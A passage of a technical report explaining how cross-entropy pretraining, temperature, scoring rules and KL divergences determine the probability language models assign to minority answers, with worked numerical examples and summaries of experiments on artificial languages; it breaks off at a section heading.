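# How pretraining objectives shape the probability language models assign to minority behaviours

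## What does it mean for a language model to give a behaviour a probability?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software can build a reply by drawing from those probabilities, adding the result to the passage and repeating. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The usual measure of error in this stage, the cross-entropy loss, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, as Saunshi, Malladi and Arora note in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020). Writers give different answers to the same question, so a model that has learned the frequencies well puts some probability on answers that most writers would reject.

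That leftover probability matters to anyone who tests models for unwanted traits. A test may show that a model flatters its users 30% of the time, or that it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. Such a result usually comes from a probability or a count based on probabilities, depending on the study.

### A question with two answers

Here is an invented test item of a common kind:

> Would you rather have 100 dollars today or 150 dollars a year from now?
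>
> (A) 150 dollars a year from now
>
> (B) 100 dollars today
>
> Answer: (

The item stops at an open bracket, so the natural continuation is a letter. Only one of the two answers shows the behaviour being tested. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 400 items of this type for each of five behaviours: sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), survival instinct, myopic reward (taking a smaller gain because it comes sooner), hallucination and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). At test time, its prompts also end at the open bracket. The invented item would belong with myopic reward, and B would count as showing it.

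Suppose 70% of the text relevant to this question answers A and 30% answers B. B is the minority behaviour, an answer or action that the model has some probability of producing but that is not the most probable one in its context. The term is neutral, since the honest or cautious answer to another question could be the minority one.

### What the model computes at the open bracket

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building that vocabulary. It repeatedly replaces the most common pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. In the paper's example, "abcababc" becomes "dcddc" when "d" replaces "ab", and then "ede" when "e" replaces "dc". On web text this produces a vocabulary of the order of ten thousand tokens,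 in which most common words are a single token. The letter "B" after the bracket is one token, while "100 dollars today" is several.

For every token in the vocabulary the network outputs a number, the logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, then

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. After "The food was", to take an example from Saunshi and colleagues, a model could put high probability on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". At the open bracket of the test item, let the logit of "A" be 2.00 and that of "B" 1.15, and leave out all other tokens for the moment. The exponentials are 7.39 and 3.16, so A gets 7.39/10.55, or about 0.70, and B gets about 0.30. Only the gap between the logits counts: adding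 5 to both would change nothing. It also follows from the formula that no token with a finite logit ever gets a probability of exactly zero. That a model gives some behaviour a probability above zero is therefore hardly news, and the size of the probability is what needs explaining.

Comparing only the probabilities of the answer options can mislead, because other tokens may hold most of the probability. Saunshi and colleagues consider judging a film review by whether ":)" or ":(" is the likelier next word. Words that start sentences, such as "The", would get far more probability than either, so they append a phrase such as "This movie is" to the review. The open bracket in a test item similarly shifts probability towards the answer options, though some still goes to other tokens. A common practice is to rescale the probabilities of the option letters so that they sum to 1, which is how *Speak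 vs. Know* (2026) defines a model's answer distribution. After rescaling, a model with 0.07 on "A", 0.03 on "B" and 0.90 on other tokens looks the same as a model with 0.70 on "A" and 0.30 on "B".

### From one token to a whole reply

Most replies are longer than a letter. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$ as a product, with each token conditional on the prompt and on everything before it:

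$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If "B" has probability 0.30, a closing bracket after it has probability 0.95, and the special token that ends the reply then has probability 0.80, the bare reply "B)" has probability 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 0.23. The remaining 0.07 of the 0.30 belongs to replies that begin with "B" but continue differently, for instance with a reason. Baptista and colleagues note that sampling one token at a time from the model's distributions produces whole replies with exactly these probabilities. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) points out that pretraining evaluates each prediction after real text from the corpus. When a model writes a reply, it instead conditions on tokens it has produced itself.

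A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. A reply of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about half a percent. Any single wording of a long reply will therefore have a low probability, even if the behaviour it shows is very common. The probability of the behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that show it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, define an outcome's probability this way, using a parser to assign each possible reply to an outcome. "B", "today, please" and "I'd take the hundred now" all count towards B. Some replies are hard to assign. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask what a parser should do with "probably heads" as a report of a coin toss, and the same problem would arise with "today, unless I could be sure of the money".

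Computing the sum is rarely practical. Even for three-letter airport codes, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) puts the number of network runs needed for a full distribution over 300 airports at 300 to 900, and free text has no such short list of possible replies. Researchers therefore often sample replies and count how many show the behaviour. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses 200 calls per condition. With 200 independent replies and a true share of 30%, the sampled share will fall between about 24% and 36% in 95% of samples, which is precise enough to distinguish 30% from 10% but not from 33%.

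### Temperature

Whoever runs the model can also change the distribution just before sampling by setting the temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 1, the item's probabilities stay at 0.70 and 0.30. At 0.5, the logits 2.00 and 1.15 become 4.00 and 2.30, and the probability of B falls to about 0.15. At 0.2, it falls to 0.014. Temperatures above 1 raise the probability of B, which reaches about 0.40 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and so would never answer B here. The network is the same in all these cases, so a model that gives B a probability of 30% at a temperature of 1 may answer B only about once in seventy replies when run at 0.2.

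### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Comparing a model with its training text, or with a survey, calls for a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the text splits 70/30 between two answers and a model splits 90/10, the probabilities differ by 0.2 for each answer, and the distance is half the sum of those differences, or 0.2. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) uses this measure instead of the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence because Kullback–Leibler divergence can become infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to an answer that the other includes. Surveys produce such zeros whenever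 no respondent picks an option.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 four-option questions from a Pew Research Center survey. A flat guess of 25% for each option was on average 0.271 away from people's actual answers, so a distance of 0.2 is not small, at least on questions like those.

### Base models and post-trained models

"The model" can mean a base model or a post-trained model. A base model has been pretrained on text but has had no instruction or preference training, and it continues documents. Developers train base models further to make post-trained models, which include the assistants most people use.

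One form of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the cross-entropy loss but trains the model on a much smaller set of instructions with suitable replies. The model then learns to match the frequencies in those replies. If the people who assemble the set always answer the money question with A, the set contains nothing corresponding to the 30% of the original text that answered differently. Another form, reinforcement learning, has the model generate replies and raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. Wagner and Abend stress that the reward goes to individual replies and never to a distribution. If reward were the only objective and A earned even slightly more than B, the model would get the highest average reward by always answering A. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which counteracts this tendency.

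Studying these effects requires the base and final versions of a model, and ideally the stages in between. Developers of some open models release all of these. *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, follows OLMo 2 7B from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse replies), then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This is not possible for the most capable commercial systems because, as Grief-Albert and colleagues observe, their base versions are not public.

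### Four numbers that can all pass for "30%"

Return to the money question and suppose that a model has learned it slightly wrong, with 0.25 on "B" and 0.75 on "A". Someone samples from it at a temperature of 0.5, and the letter that comes first settles the reply. Suppose too that every item in the test has the same probabilities as this one. Four numbers then describe the model's relation to B:

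| Quantity | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the text | Share of the relevant training text that answers B | 30% |
| First-token probability | Probability of the token "B" at the open bracket | 25% |
| Sampled frequency | Share of complete sampled replies that choose B | 10% |
| Majority-count score | Share of test items on which B is the likelier answer | 0% |

All of these are valid, but a careless summary could describe any of them as "how often the model chooses B". The recurring question in the rest of this report is when one can be used in place of another.

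The frequency in the text is usually the hardest to obtain. Many developers do not disclose their training data, and those that disclose it report enormous quantities, about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 according to Baptista and colleagues. Developers also filter the text and rebalance its sources, which shifts the frequencies. Even researchers with full access must decide which passages are relevant to a question that may never appear word for word in the data. The frequency in text can also differ from the frequency in the population. Writers tend to leave out what is obvious, and Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green.

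First-token probability takes only one run of the network to compute, but it measures the probability of an answer only if the reply starts with that answer. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) also uses myopic-reward items, but its models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers read the letter from the final answer, which they can use to calculate a sampled frequency. For such a model, the probability of "B" immediately after the question may have little relation to the final answer. The order and labelling of the options can also change the first-token probability, which is why Grief-Albert and colleagues collected free-text replies and had another model sort them.

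Asking the model to state percentages gives another number, which may differ from all four. Arabi and colleagues told a small instruction-trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to toss a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678, although in most of their tests it could correctly state the distribution the prompt described.

The majority-count score is the easiest to mistake for something else, partly because of its names. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compares two prewritten replies to each prompt, one sycophantic and one not. It computes each reply's average log probability per token, so that length does not determine the result, and scores the prompt 1 if the sycophantic reply has the higher average and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is its "expected sycophancy rate". The model writes nothing during the test,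 so the rate is the share of prompts on which it gives the sycophantic reply the higher average, not the share of its replies that are sycophantic. If two-letter items were scored in the same way, a model that gave the tested answer a probability of 0.51 on every item would get 100%, and one that gave it 0.49 would get zero, although a sample of 200 replies would be too small to tell the two models apart.

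## Why does cross-entropy training leave probability on minority answers?

On the money question, a base model that gives B a probability of 30% has reached the lowest average loss that the text allows. More training on the same kind of text will not remove B, because giving B less probability would raise the average loss. This corrects the common explanation that B keeps some probability because cross-entropy tends to spread probability widely.

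### The loss and its minimum

The cross-entropy loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. If a document continues with "B" and the model gave "B" a probability of 0.30, the loss is 1.20 nats. At a probability of 0.01, it would have been 4.61 nats. Pretraining lowers the average loss over the corpus.

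Take one context. Let $p(k)$ be the share of the text in which token $k$ comes next, and $q(k)$ the model's probability for it. The average loss in that context is

$$L(q) = -\sum_k p(k)\ln q(k)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_k p(k)\ln p(k)$ splits the loss into two parts:

$$L(q) = \underbrace{-\sum_k p(k)\ln p(k)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k p(k)\ln\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

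$H(p)$ is the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. It does not depend on the model. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model to the data, and it is the only part that training can reduce. It can never be negative. For every positive number $x$, $\ln x \le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$. Putting $q(k)/p(k)$ in place of $x$, and summing over the tokens that occur, gives

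$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = -\sum_k p(k)\ln\frac{q(k)}{p(k)} \;\ge\; -\sum_k p(k)\left(\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}-1\right) = 1-\sum_k q(k) \;\ge\; 0$$

Cross-entropy loss reaches its minimum only when the model's probability $q(k)$ equals the data's probability $p(k)$ for every token $k$. Saunshi and colleagues state this result for every context that occurs in the corpus.

For the money question the average loss is $-0.7\ln q(A) - 0.3\ln q(B)$, which takes these values:

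| Model's split, A/B | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 75/25 | 0.617 | 0.006 |
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 90/10 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 99/1 | 1.389 | 0.778 |
| 100/0 | infinite | infinite |

If 70% of the answers in the data are A and 30% are B, a model that gives A a probability of 99% has twice the expected loss of a model that gives each answer 50%. Predictions of 50/50 and 90/10 are equally far from the data in total variation distance (0.2), but 90/10 adds nearly twice as much loss above the minimum. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) shows that this asymmetry holds generally for the logarithmic score, which penalises too little uncertainty more heavily than too much.

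### How single documents move the logits

No document contains a 70/30 split. Each one continues with "A" or with "B", and the split has to come out of many small updates that pull in opposite directions. Writing $q$ as a softmax of the logits $z$ turns the loss into

$$L = -\sum_k p(k)\,z_k + \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and the derivative with respect to one logit is simply

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q(k) - p(k)$$

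or model probability minus data frequency. Training moves each logit against its gradient. B's logit rises if the model gives B less than 30% and falls if the model gives it more, and at 70/30 the gradient is zero for both answers. At 50/50 the gradient on B is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, which pushes B down. Nothing in the loss draws answers towards an even split.

In ten typical documents, seven continue with "A" and three with "B". Each "A" document pushes B's logit down in proportion to B's current probability, and each "B" document pushes it up in proportion to one minus that probability. When B's probability is 0.30, the downward pushes total 7 × 0.30 = 2.1 and the upward pushes total 3 × 0.70 = 2.1, so they cancel. When it is 0.01, the downward pushes total 0.07 and the upward pushes total 2.97, so training raises B's probability back toward 0.30.

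Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, reach the same conclusion using reinforcement learning. They show that cross-entropy is equivalent to a scheme in which the model samples a token and receives a reward of $1/q$ if it matches the text, where $q$ is the probability the model gave that token. A matching "B" would receive a reward of about 3.3 at a probability of 0.30 and 100 at a probability of 0.01, which exactly offsets how rarely the model would sample it. Tokens that do not match get no reward and no penalty, and lose probability only because the softmax must sum to 1. Changing this reward changes the distribution the model learns, as a later section discusses.

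A model can learn a 70/30 split between answers even though long passages rarely occur twice in its corpus. All contexts share the same parameters, so documents that ask similar questions update the same weights. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) also note in *The Coverage Principle* that compute-optimal training typically makes one pass over the corpus or less. Each update therefore comes from text that is new to the model, and on average it moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies of the source. A model that memorised its whole corpus would show no such split, because the loss on a passage that appears once is lowest when its continuation gets a probability of 1.

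The theorem also doesn't cover contexts that never occur in the data, and the invented money item is presumably one of them. A model's behaviour there depends on how it generalises from related text, so "the data's split" is a useful idealisation.

### Accuracy has a different optimum

Suppose 70% of writers answer A and 30% answer B, and developers score a model by how often its answer matches the writer's. If the model answers B with probability $q$, it matches with probability $0.7(1-q)+0.3q = 0.7-0.4q$, so the best $q$ is zero. Always answering A matches 70% of the time, while sampling at 70/30 matches 58% of the time. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) make this point with a biased coin. They distinguish distribution estimation, which aims to reproduce frequencies, from response prediction, which aims to return one correct answer. They stress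 that the two conflict, because calibrating a model to the data lowers its accuracy.

Top-1 accuracy, which scores only the model's most likely token, is 70% for every $q$ below one half. Like the majority-count score, it does not depend on how much more probable that token is than the next most likely one.

Accuracy is not a strictly proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if reporting the true distribution gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, is strictly proper. So is the Brier score, which uses squared differences between probabilities and outcomes. On the money question, the Brier score treats 50/50 and 90/10 as equally bad, but its optimum is also 70/30, so the 30%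 on B does not depend on using the logarithm.

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper scoring rule that is local, meaning that it needs only the probability of the outcome that occurred. This matters in practice because a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens allows $10^{200}$ possible replies of 50 tokens. A Brier score over whole replies would need a probability for every one of them, while the logarithmic score needs only the probability of the reply that occurred. Shao and colleagues also show that if every next-token distribution matches the data, so does their product, which gives the probability of a whole reply. An ideal model would therefore give a long, reasoned defence of taking the money today the same probability as it has in the training text.

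Wagner and Abend caution that the ideal model's probabilities depend on what the text records. If documents faithfully report the tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the ideal model gives heads a probability of 70%. If the documents instead record people's best guesses about the next toss, sensible writers will all put heads, so the ideal model gives heads a probability of 100%.

### Forward KL, reverse KL and "mode-covering"

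Accounts of language-model training often explain the leftover probability in another way. KL divergence is not symmetric, and cross-entropy minimises the version that averages over the data, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, known as forward KL. Reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages over the model's own outputs. For a model that always answers A, forward KL is infinite, because the data contain an answer to which the model gives zero. Reverse KL is only $\ln(1/0.7)$, or 0.357 nats, since the model never produces a B that would enter the average. This is why *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), like many textbooks, calls forward KL mass-covering or mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. (A mode is a peak of a distribution.)

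*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact version of the contrast for a target made of several non-overlapping parts and a model that can reproduce only one of them. The reverse KL of choosing a part is the negative logarithm of that part's weight, so choosing the largest part always minimises it. The reverse KL is 0.357 nats for choosing answer A (weight 0.7) and 1.204 nats for choosing B (weight 0.3), with no separate penalty for leaving out the other answer.

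But these results concern a model that cannot match its target. A softmax over "A" and "B" can represent any split, so both KL divergences are zero at 70/30 and positive everywhere else. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, add that the two gradients agree to first order near this shared minimum. A model that can match its target and starts close to it therefore learns in the same way under either divergence. An ideal model gives B 30% because the loss has its minimum at the data's distribution, not because of the direction of the KL.

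If a model can fit the data, cross-entropy training favours giving each answer its share of the text, so a 99/1 split in the text gives a 99/1 split in the ideal model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes a model under forward KL as spreading probability broadly to cover the main modes of its target. A reader could wrongly take this to mean that cross-entropy lifts minority answers above their share.

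A softmax never outputs zero, so a probability above zero doesn't show that mode-covering protects an answer in the data. Pinsker's inequality is more informative. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, uses it to show that if the forward KL is below $\delta$, no outcome's probability is off by more than $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. On the money question, an excess loss of 0.02 nats would keep B between 20% and 40%.

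The same bound constrains rare answers very little. If an answer makes up 1% of the relevant text and a model gives it 0.01%, a hundred times too little, the excess loss is only about 0.036 nats. That is less than half the excess loss of a coin flip on the money question. The penalty for underestimating an answer grows with the logarithm of the shortfall, but it is multiplied by the answer's frequency, so training corrects the probability of a rare answer only weakly.

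Limited data add to the problem, because a sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of missing an answer whose true frequency is 1%. A model that matched such a sample exactly would give the answer zero probability. Chen and colleagues use this case to show that KL divergence can be infinite for a model that is wrong about very little. Their alternative, the coverage profile, is the share of the data's responses to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of their true probability, for some chosen $N$. In the two-answer case, either the sample is large enough to contain the rare answer at roughly its true rate, or the answer is so rare that missing it leaves little uncovered. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the uncovered share shrinks as the data grow, for models fitted by maximum likelihood and assuming that some available model can match the data. Their bound does not depend explicitly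 on response length. This is reassuring for developers who want to find one correct solution among many samples, but less so for someone testing for rare harmful behaviour, because that behaviour may fall within the small uncovered share.

### When the model cannot fit the data

The two divergences produce different results once the model is too limited to match its target. The standard illustration is a single bell curve that has to fit two peaks. Suppose the money question asked how many dollars a year from now are worth 100 today, and 70% of writers answered close to 110 and 30% close to 200, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) gives the solution for such cases. Minimizing forward KL gives the curve the mean and variance of all the answers combined, so here it peaks at 137 dollars and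 has a standard deviation of about 42. Nearly half of its probability lies between 125 and 185, where almost nobody answers. Minimizing reverse KL fits the curve to one of the peaks and leaves almost no probability on the other.

A model that covers minority answers can also put probability on answers that no one gave. The labels "mode-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL describe only tendencies. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows a reverse-KL fit to two peaks that also spreads across both.

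A language model at the open bracket can give high probability to two letters at once, but it is limited by having to use the same weights for an enormous number of contexts. Zucchet and Linderman built a toy model in which a single layer of weights maps 2,048 contexts, each a fixed random vector of 128 numbers, to distributions over 64 tokens. The layer cannot reproduce all the target distributions at once. Under forward KL, the average entropy of its predictions was higher than that of the targets. Under reverse KL, it was usually lower, except when the task was so hard that reverse KL raised it too.

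The forward-KL result is a theorem, and the logit gradient is enough to derive it. Multiply all of a model's logits by a common factor. At a minimum of the loss, a tiny change in that factor makes no difference, so the average of $\sum_k (q(k)-p(k))\,z_k$ over contexts must be zero. The model's logits then have the same average under its own distribution as under the data. Since the entropy and the loss differ only in which of these averages they use, they must be equal:

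$$\text{average entropy of the model} = \text{average loss} = \text{average entropy of the data} + \text{average KL}$$

A model that fits the data imperfectly is thus more uncertain than the data, on average. Zucchet and Linderman found that entropy closely matched loss on the pretraining text for OLMo 2 models of several sizes. They conclude that pretrained models tend to put probability on continuations outside the data rather than being overconfident about likely ones.

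That conclusion holds only on average, and a capacity limit can shrink a particular minority answer as well as inflate it. Imagine a model too small to distinguish the money question from another, equally common question on which only 2% of the text answers B. It must give both questions the same split, and the loss is lowest at the mean of the two frequencies, 16%. Consistent with the theorem, the model's entropy is 0.440 nats, above the mean of 0.354 in the data. But the probability of the minority answer falls from 30% to 16% on the money question and rises from 2% to 16% on the other. The direction of the change depends on which contexts the model fails to distinguish.

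The output layer limits even a model that reads the context perfectly, because it represents each token by a vector with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, with these vectors fixed, the best such model matches the data in the average vector of the next token, but may not match it in the probabilities of individual tokens. Two tokens with identical vectors, for example, always get identical probabilities, however unevenly writers use them. How far real models depart from their data has to be measured.

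### Many speakers, one prediction

So far the 30% has had no author. In a real corpus it comes from people who differ, and the model usually cannot see who is writing. Replace the money question with a statement that people accept or reject. Suppose that 60% of the documents come from a group that agrees 90% of the time, and 40% from a group that agrees 20% of the time. Without any sign of who is writing, the right prediction is

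$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

The 62% for agreement and the 38% for disagreement both come from mixing two groups of writers, and no writer in either group agrees 62% of the time. The smaller group contributes 32 of the 38 points on disagreement, so the 38% does not measure the strength of a single wavering disposition.

If the context reveals the group, the prediction should move to 90% or 20%. Partial evidence should move it part of the way. For example, if a phrase appears in 30% of the larger group's documents and 5% of the smaller group's, seeing it raises the probability of the larger group to 0.18/0.20, or 90%, and the prediction should become 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Training favours using such evidence because it lowers the loss. The best average loss is 0.664 nats with no information about the group and 0.395 nats with full information.

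The model also conditions on its own output. Suppose a second statement divides the groups in the same way. If the model has just sampled "disagree", the smaller group accounts for 84% of documents that begin that way, and the correct probability of agreeing with the second statement is 31%. After a sampled "agree", it is 81%. An ideal model would therefore be consistent within a reply but vary between replies, as if each reply came from a different author. A test that presents each item in isolation measures only the 62% probability of agreeing when there is no earlier answer.

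### A worked case: inferring whether a text is reliable

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies a network small enough that researchers can observe how it learns this kind of inference. The hidden property is whether a text is truthful. Each training example pairs two subjects with attributes, such as France's capital with "Paris" and Churchill's nationality with "British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the generator draws both at random from the full list. The first pair therefore indicates whether the text is truthful, which helps the network predict the second attribute.

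A network that has memorised the facts but ignores the first pair does best by making the mixture prediction again, giving the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$ every time. A network that uses the first pair can put all its probability on the correct second attribute when the first pair is correct, and spread it over the whole list when the first pair is wrong. For a long list, this lowers the average loss per prediction by $-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$ nats, which is 0.693 if half the texts are truthful, 0.611 if 70% are, and 0.056 if 99% are.

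Even this small reduction in loss was enough for the network to learn to distinguish truthful from untruthful texts. The main experiment used $\rho$ = 0.99, 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a one-layer transformer. Within 1,000 batches of training, the network had memorised the facts and gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 in both kinds of text. After around 7,500 batches, or about a million examples, a linear classifier could use the network's internal activations to tell the two kinds apart. At roughly the same time, the probability of the correct attribute in untruthful texts began to fall. This happened later when untruthful texts were rarer, but it still happened when they made up one example in a thousand.

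The mechanism is visible in a simplified version of the network. When a subject and its attribute match, their contributions to the internal state partly cancel, leaving a shorter vector. A normalisation step then rescales every state to the same length, which magnifies what is left and widens the gaps between logits. After a mismatch, less cancels and the distribution stays flatter, as if the softmax had a higher temperature.

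It is less clear whether large models do the same. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B simple factual sentences to complete, and the correct word was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones. The model could produce that drop by imitating the preceding sentences, without representing whether a text is truthful. But adding the average difference between the model's internal states for true and false statements tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences, which is evidence against pure imitation.

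The argument also depends on untruthful statements clustering in real documents. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at 2,913 news articles and found that two event mentions from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence, because such labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. An accurate report of a cancelled merger and a called-off strike would therefore count as a cluster of falsehoods.

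"True" also has a narrow meaning in the toy setting, where it refers to the attribute that occurs most often with a subject. If most writers on a topic repeat a misconception, the same mechanism would make the misconception the sign of a normal text, and the correct answer would be the minority behaviour.

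## How closely do trained models match the frequencies in their data?

Trained models match the frequencies in their data almost exactly in some contexts and miss them badly in others. They do best when the context is common and has few continuations. Researchers need the true frequencies to measure the gap, but nobody knows these for natural language as a whole, so they have trained models on invented languages, counted continuations in a public training corpus, or compared models with people's answers.

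### A language with known probabilities

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used one language model to define the truth for others. They trained a GPT-2-medium network (GPT-2 is a family of models that OpenAI published in 2019) on 1.5 million sentences of web text, then sampled from it at a temperature of 0.85. The samples make up an artificial language, and the network gives the exact probability of every sentence in it. The researchers trained new models on 1 million sampled sentences and tested them on 500,000 others. For each test sentence $x$ they computed

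$$\text{error}(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_L(x)$$

where $p_M$ is the new model's probability and $p_L$ the true one.

The new models gave most test sentences too little probability. LeBrun and colleagues present this as a systematic tendency to underestimate, but the test sentences come from the true language, so the average error estimates the negative of the KL divergence. KL divergence is never below zero, so the average error could not have been positive. On the money question, a model with a 75/25 split has an error of +0.069 on A and −0.182 on B. Weighted by how often writers give each answer, the average is −0.006. A model with a 65/35 split gives B too much probability, yet its average is also −0.006, so a negative average shows only that the model is wrong somewhere.

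The error grew as sentences became rarer. Some of this growth is unsurprising, because rare sentences are usually long and each token adds its own error. To check whether length explained the growth, LeBrun and colleagues multiplied the average error per token by the length of the sentence. The actual errors on long sentences were larger than this product.

They also checked where the missing probability had gone. The models did not overestimate the most common sentences. The researchers then applied up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, to produce 15 million damaged versions. The model's estimates were about right after a few edits and too high after more. Strings of random tokens also got too much probability. This result is not mathematically guaranteed, because the damaged sentences are not samples from the true language. It agrees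 with Zucchet and Linderman's finding that imperfectly fitted models put probability on continuations outside the data.

When the researchers drew 500,000 fresh sentences for each of 60 rounds of training, 30 million in all, the errors shrank at first and then levelled off. Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation for the remaining errors, at least in GPT-2-medium. It has the same architecture as the network that defined the language, so some setting of its weights would have matched the language almost exactly, but training did not find it.

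The errors were also worse for languages with lower entropy, which the researchers made by sampling the original network at lower temperatures. Spreading probability too widely causes less error when the language's own probability is already spread out.

These models are old and small, and "rare" in the experiment describes the probability of an exact sentence. One of the sampled sentences, "so what's going to happen?", has a true probability of about one in 36 million. By that standard nearly every full reply is rare, including one that gives the majority answer. If a model halved the probability of every well-formed reply to the money question and gave the other half to gibberish, the split between A and B among the well-formed replies would still be 70/30. The experiment shows that models assign too little probability to individual wordings, but it does not measure whether this affects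 minority answers more.

### Numbers written as words

In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues built a simpler language out of the numbers from zero to two million, written in English words. Numbers have an order, so the researchers could choose any distribution over them and test whether a model learned its shape. They trained a GPT-2-like model with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on a 10% sample of the language, so the model had to generalise to numbers it had never seen.

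The model matched the data's frequencies well for several shapes of distribution. When all numbers were equally likely, the KL divergence fell from 0.228 at the first checkpoint to 0.004 at the last. When probability rose steadily with the size of the number, the divergence fell from 0.387 to 0.029. When probability rose and fell in a wave that repeated every ten numbers, so that a number's last word usually showed its position on the wave, the divergence fell from 0.427 to 0.007.

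The model failed to learn a wave that repeated every three numbers. No single word shows whether a number is divisible by 3, and the model ended with a roughly flat distribution, with divergence rising from 0.688 at the start to 0.732 at the end. Numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 make up 4.5% of the text under the true distribution, but a flat distribution gives them a third. A rare class of numbers can get about seven times its true share because the model can't distinguish its members from other numbers.

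The result for a binomial distribution that puts nearly all its probability on values close to one million is harder to interpret. The divergence fell from 82 to 25, which is still very large for a model whose curve looked right when plotted. KL divergence is very sensitive to probabilities near zero. Ranga and colleagues also estimated it as half the mean squared log ratio, an approximation that holds only when two distributions are close, so 25 is at best a rough figure.

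In every version of the experiment, the model also gave too much probability to numbers that often appear inside other numbers. When all numbers were equally likely, each should have had a probability of about five in ten million, but the model gave the numbers from "one" to "ten" and the multiples of ten more than that, and it gave "one" the most.

Some counting suggests why. Of the two million numbers, 1,101,101 begin with the word "one", because "one million", "one thousand" and "one hundred" all do. Only the number 1 stops there, so the correct probability of stopping after an initial "one" is about 0.0000009. But many longer numbers end in "one", and stopping is correct there. If the model generalises slightly from those cases and gives stopping after an initial "one" a probability of 0.00001, it will produce the number 1 about eleven times as often as it should.

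Ranga and colleagues expect the same in natural language, and suggest that a model that has read more "yes" answers than "no" answers would lean towards "yes" whatever the question. Their experiment does not test this, and results from a 6.3-million-parameter model are weak evidence about large ones. If the bias does carry over, part of the probability a model assigns to a lettered option in a multiple-choice test would come from the letter itself, since "A" is a much more common token than "B" in ordinary English.

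### Counting continuations in the training data

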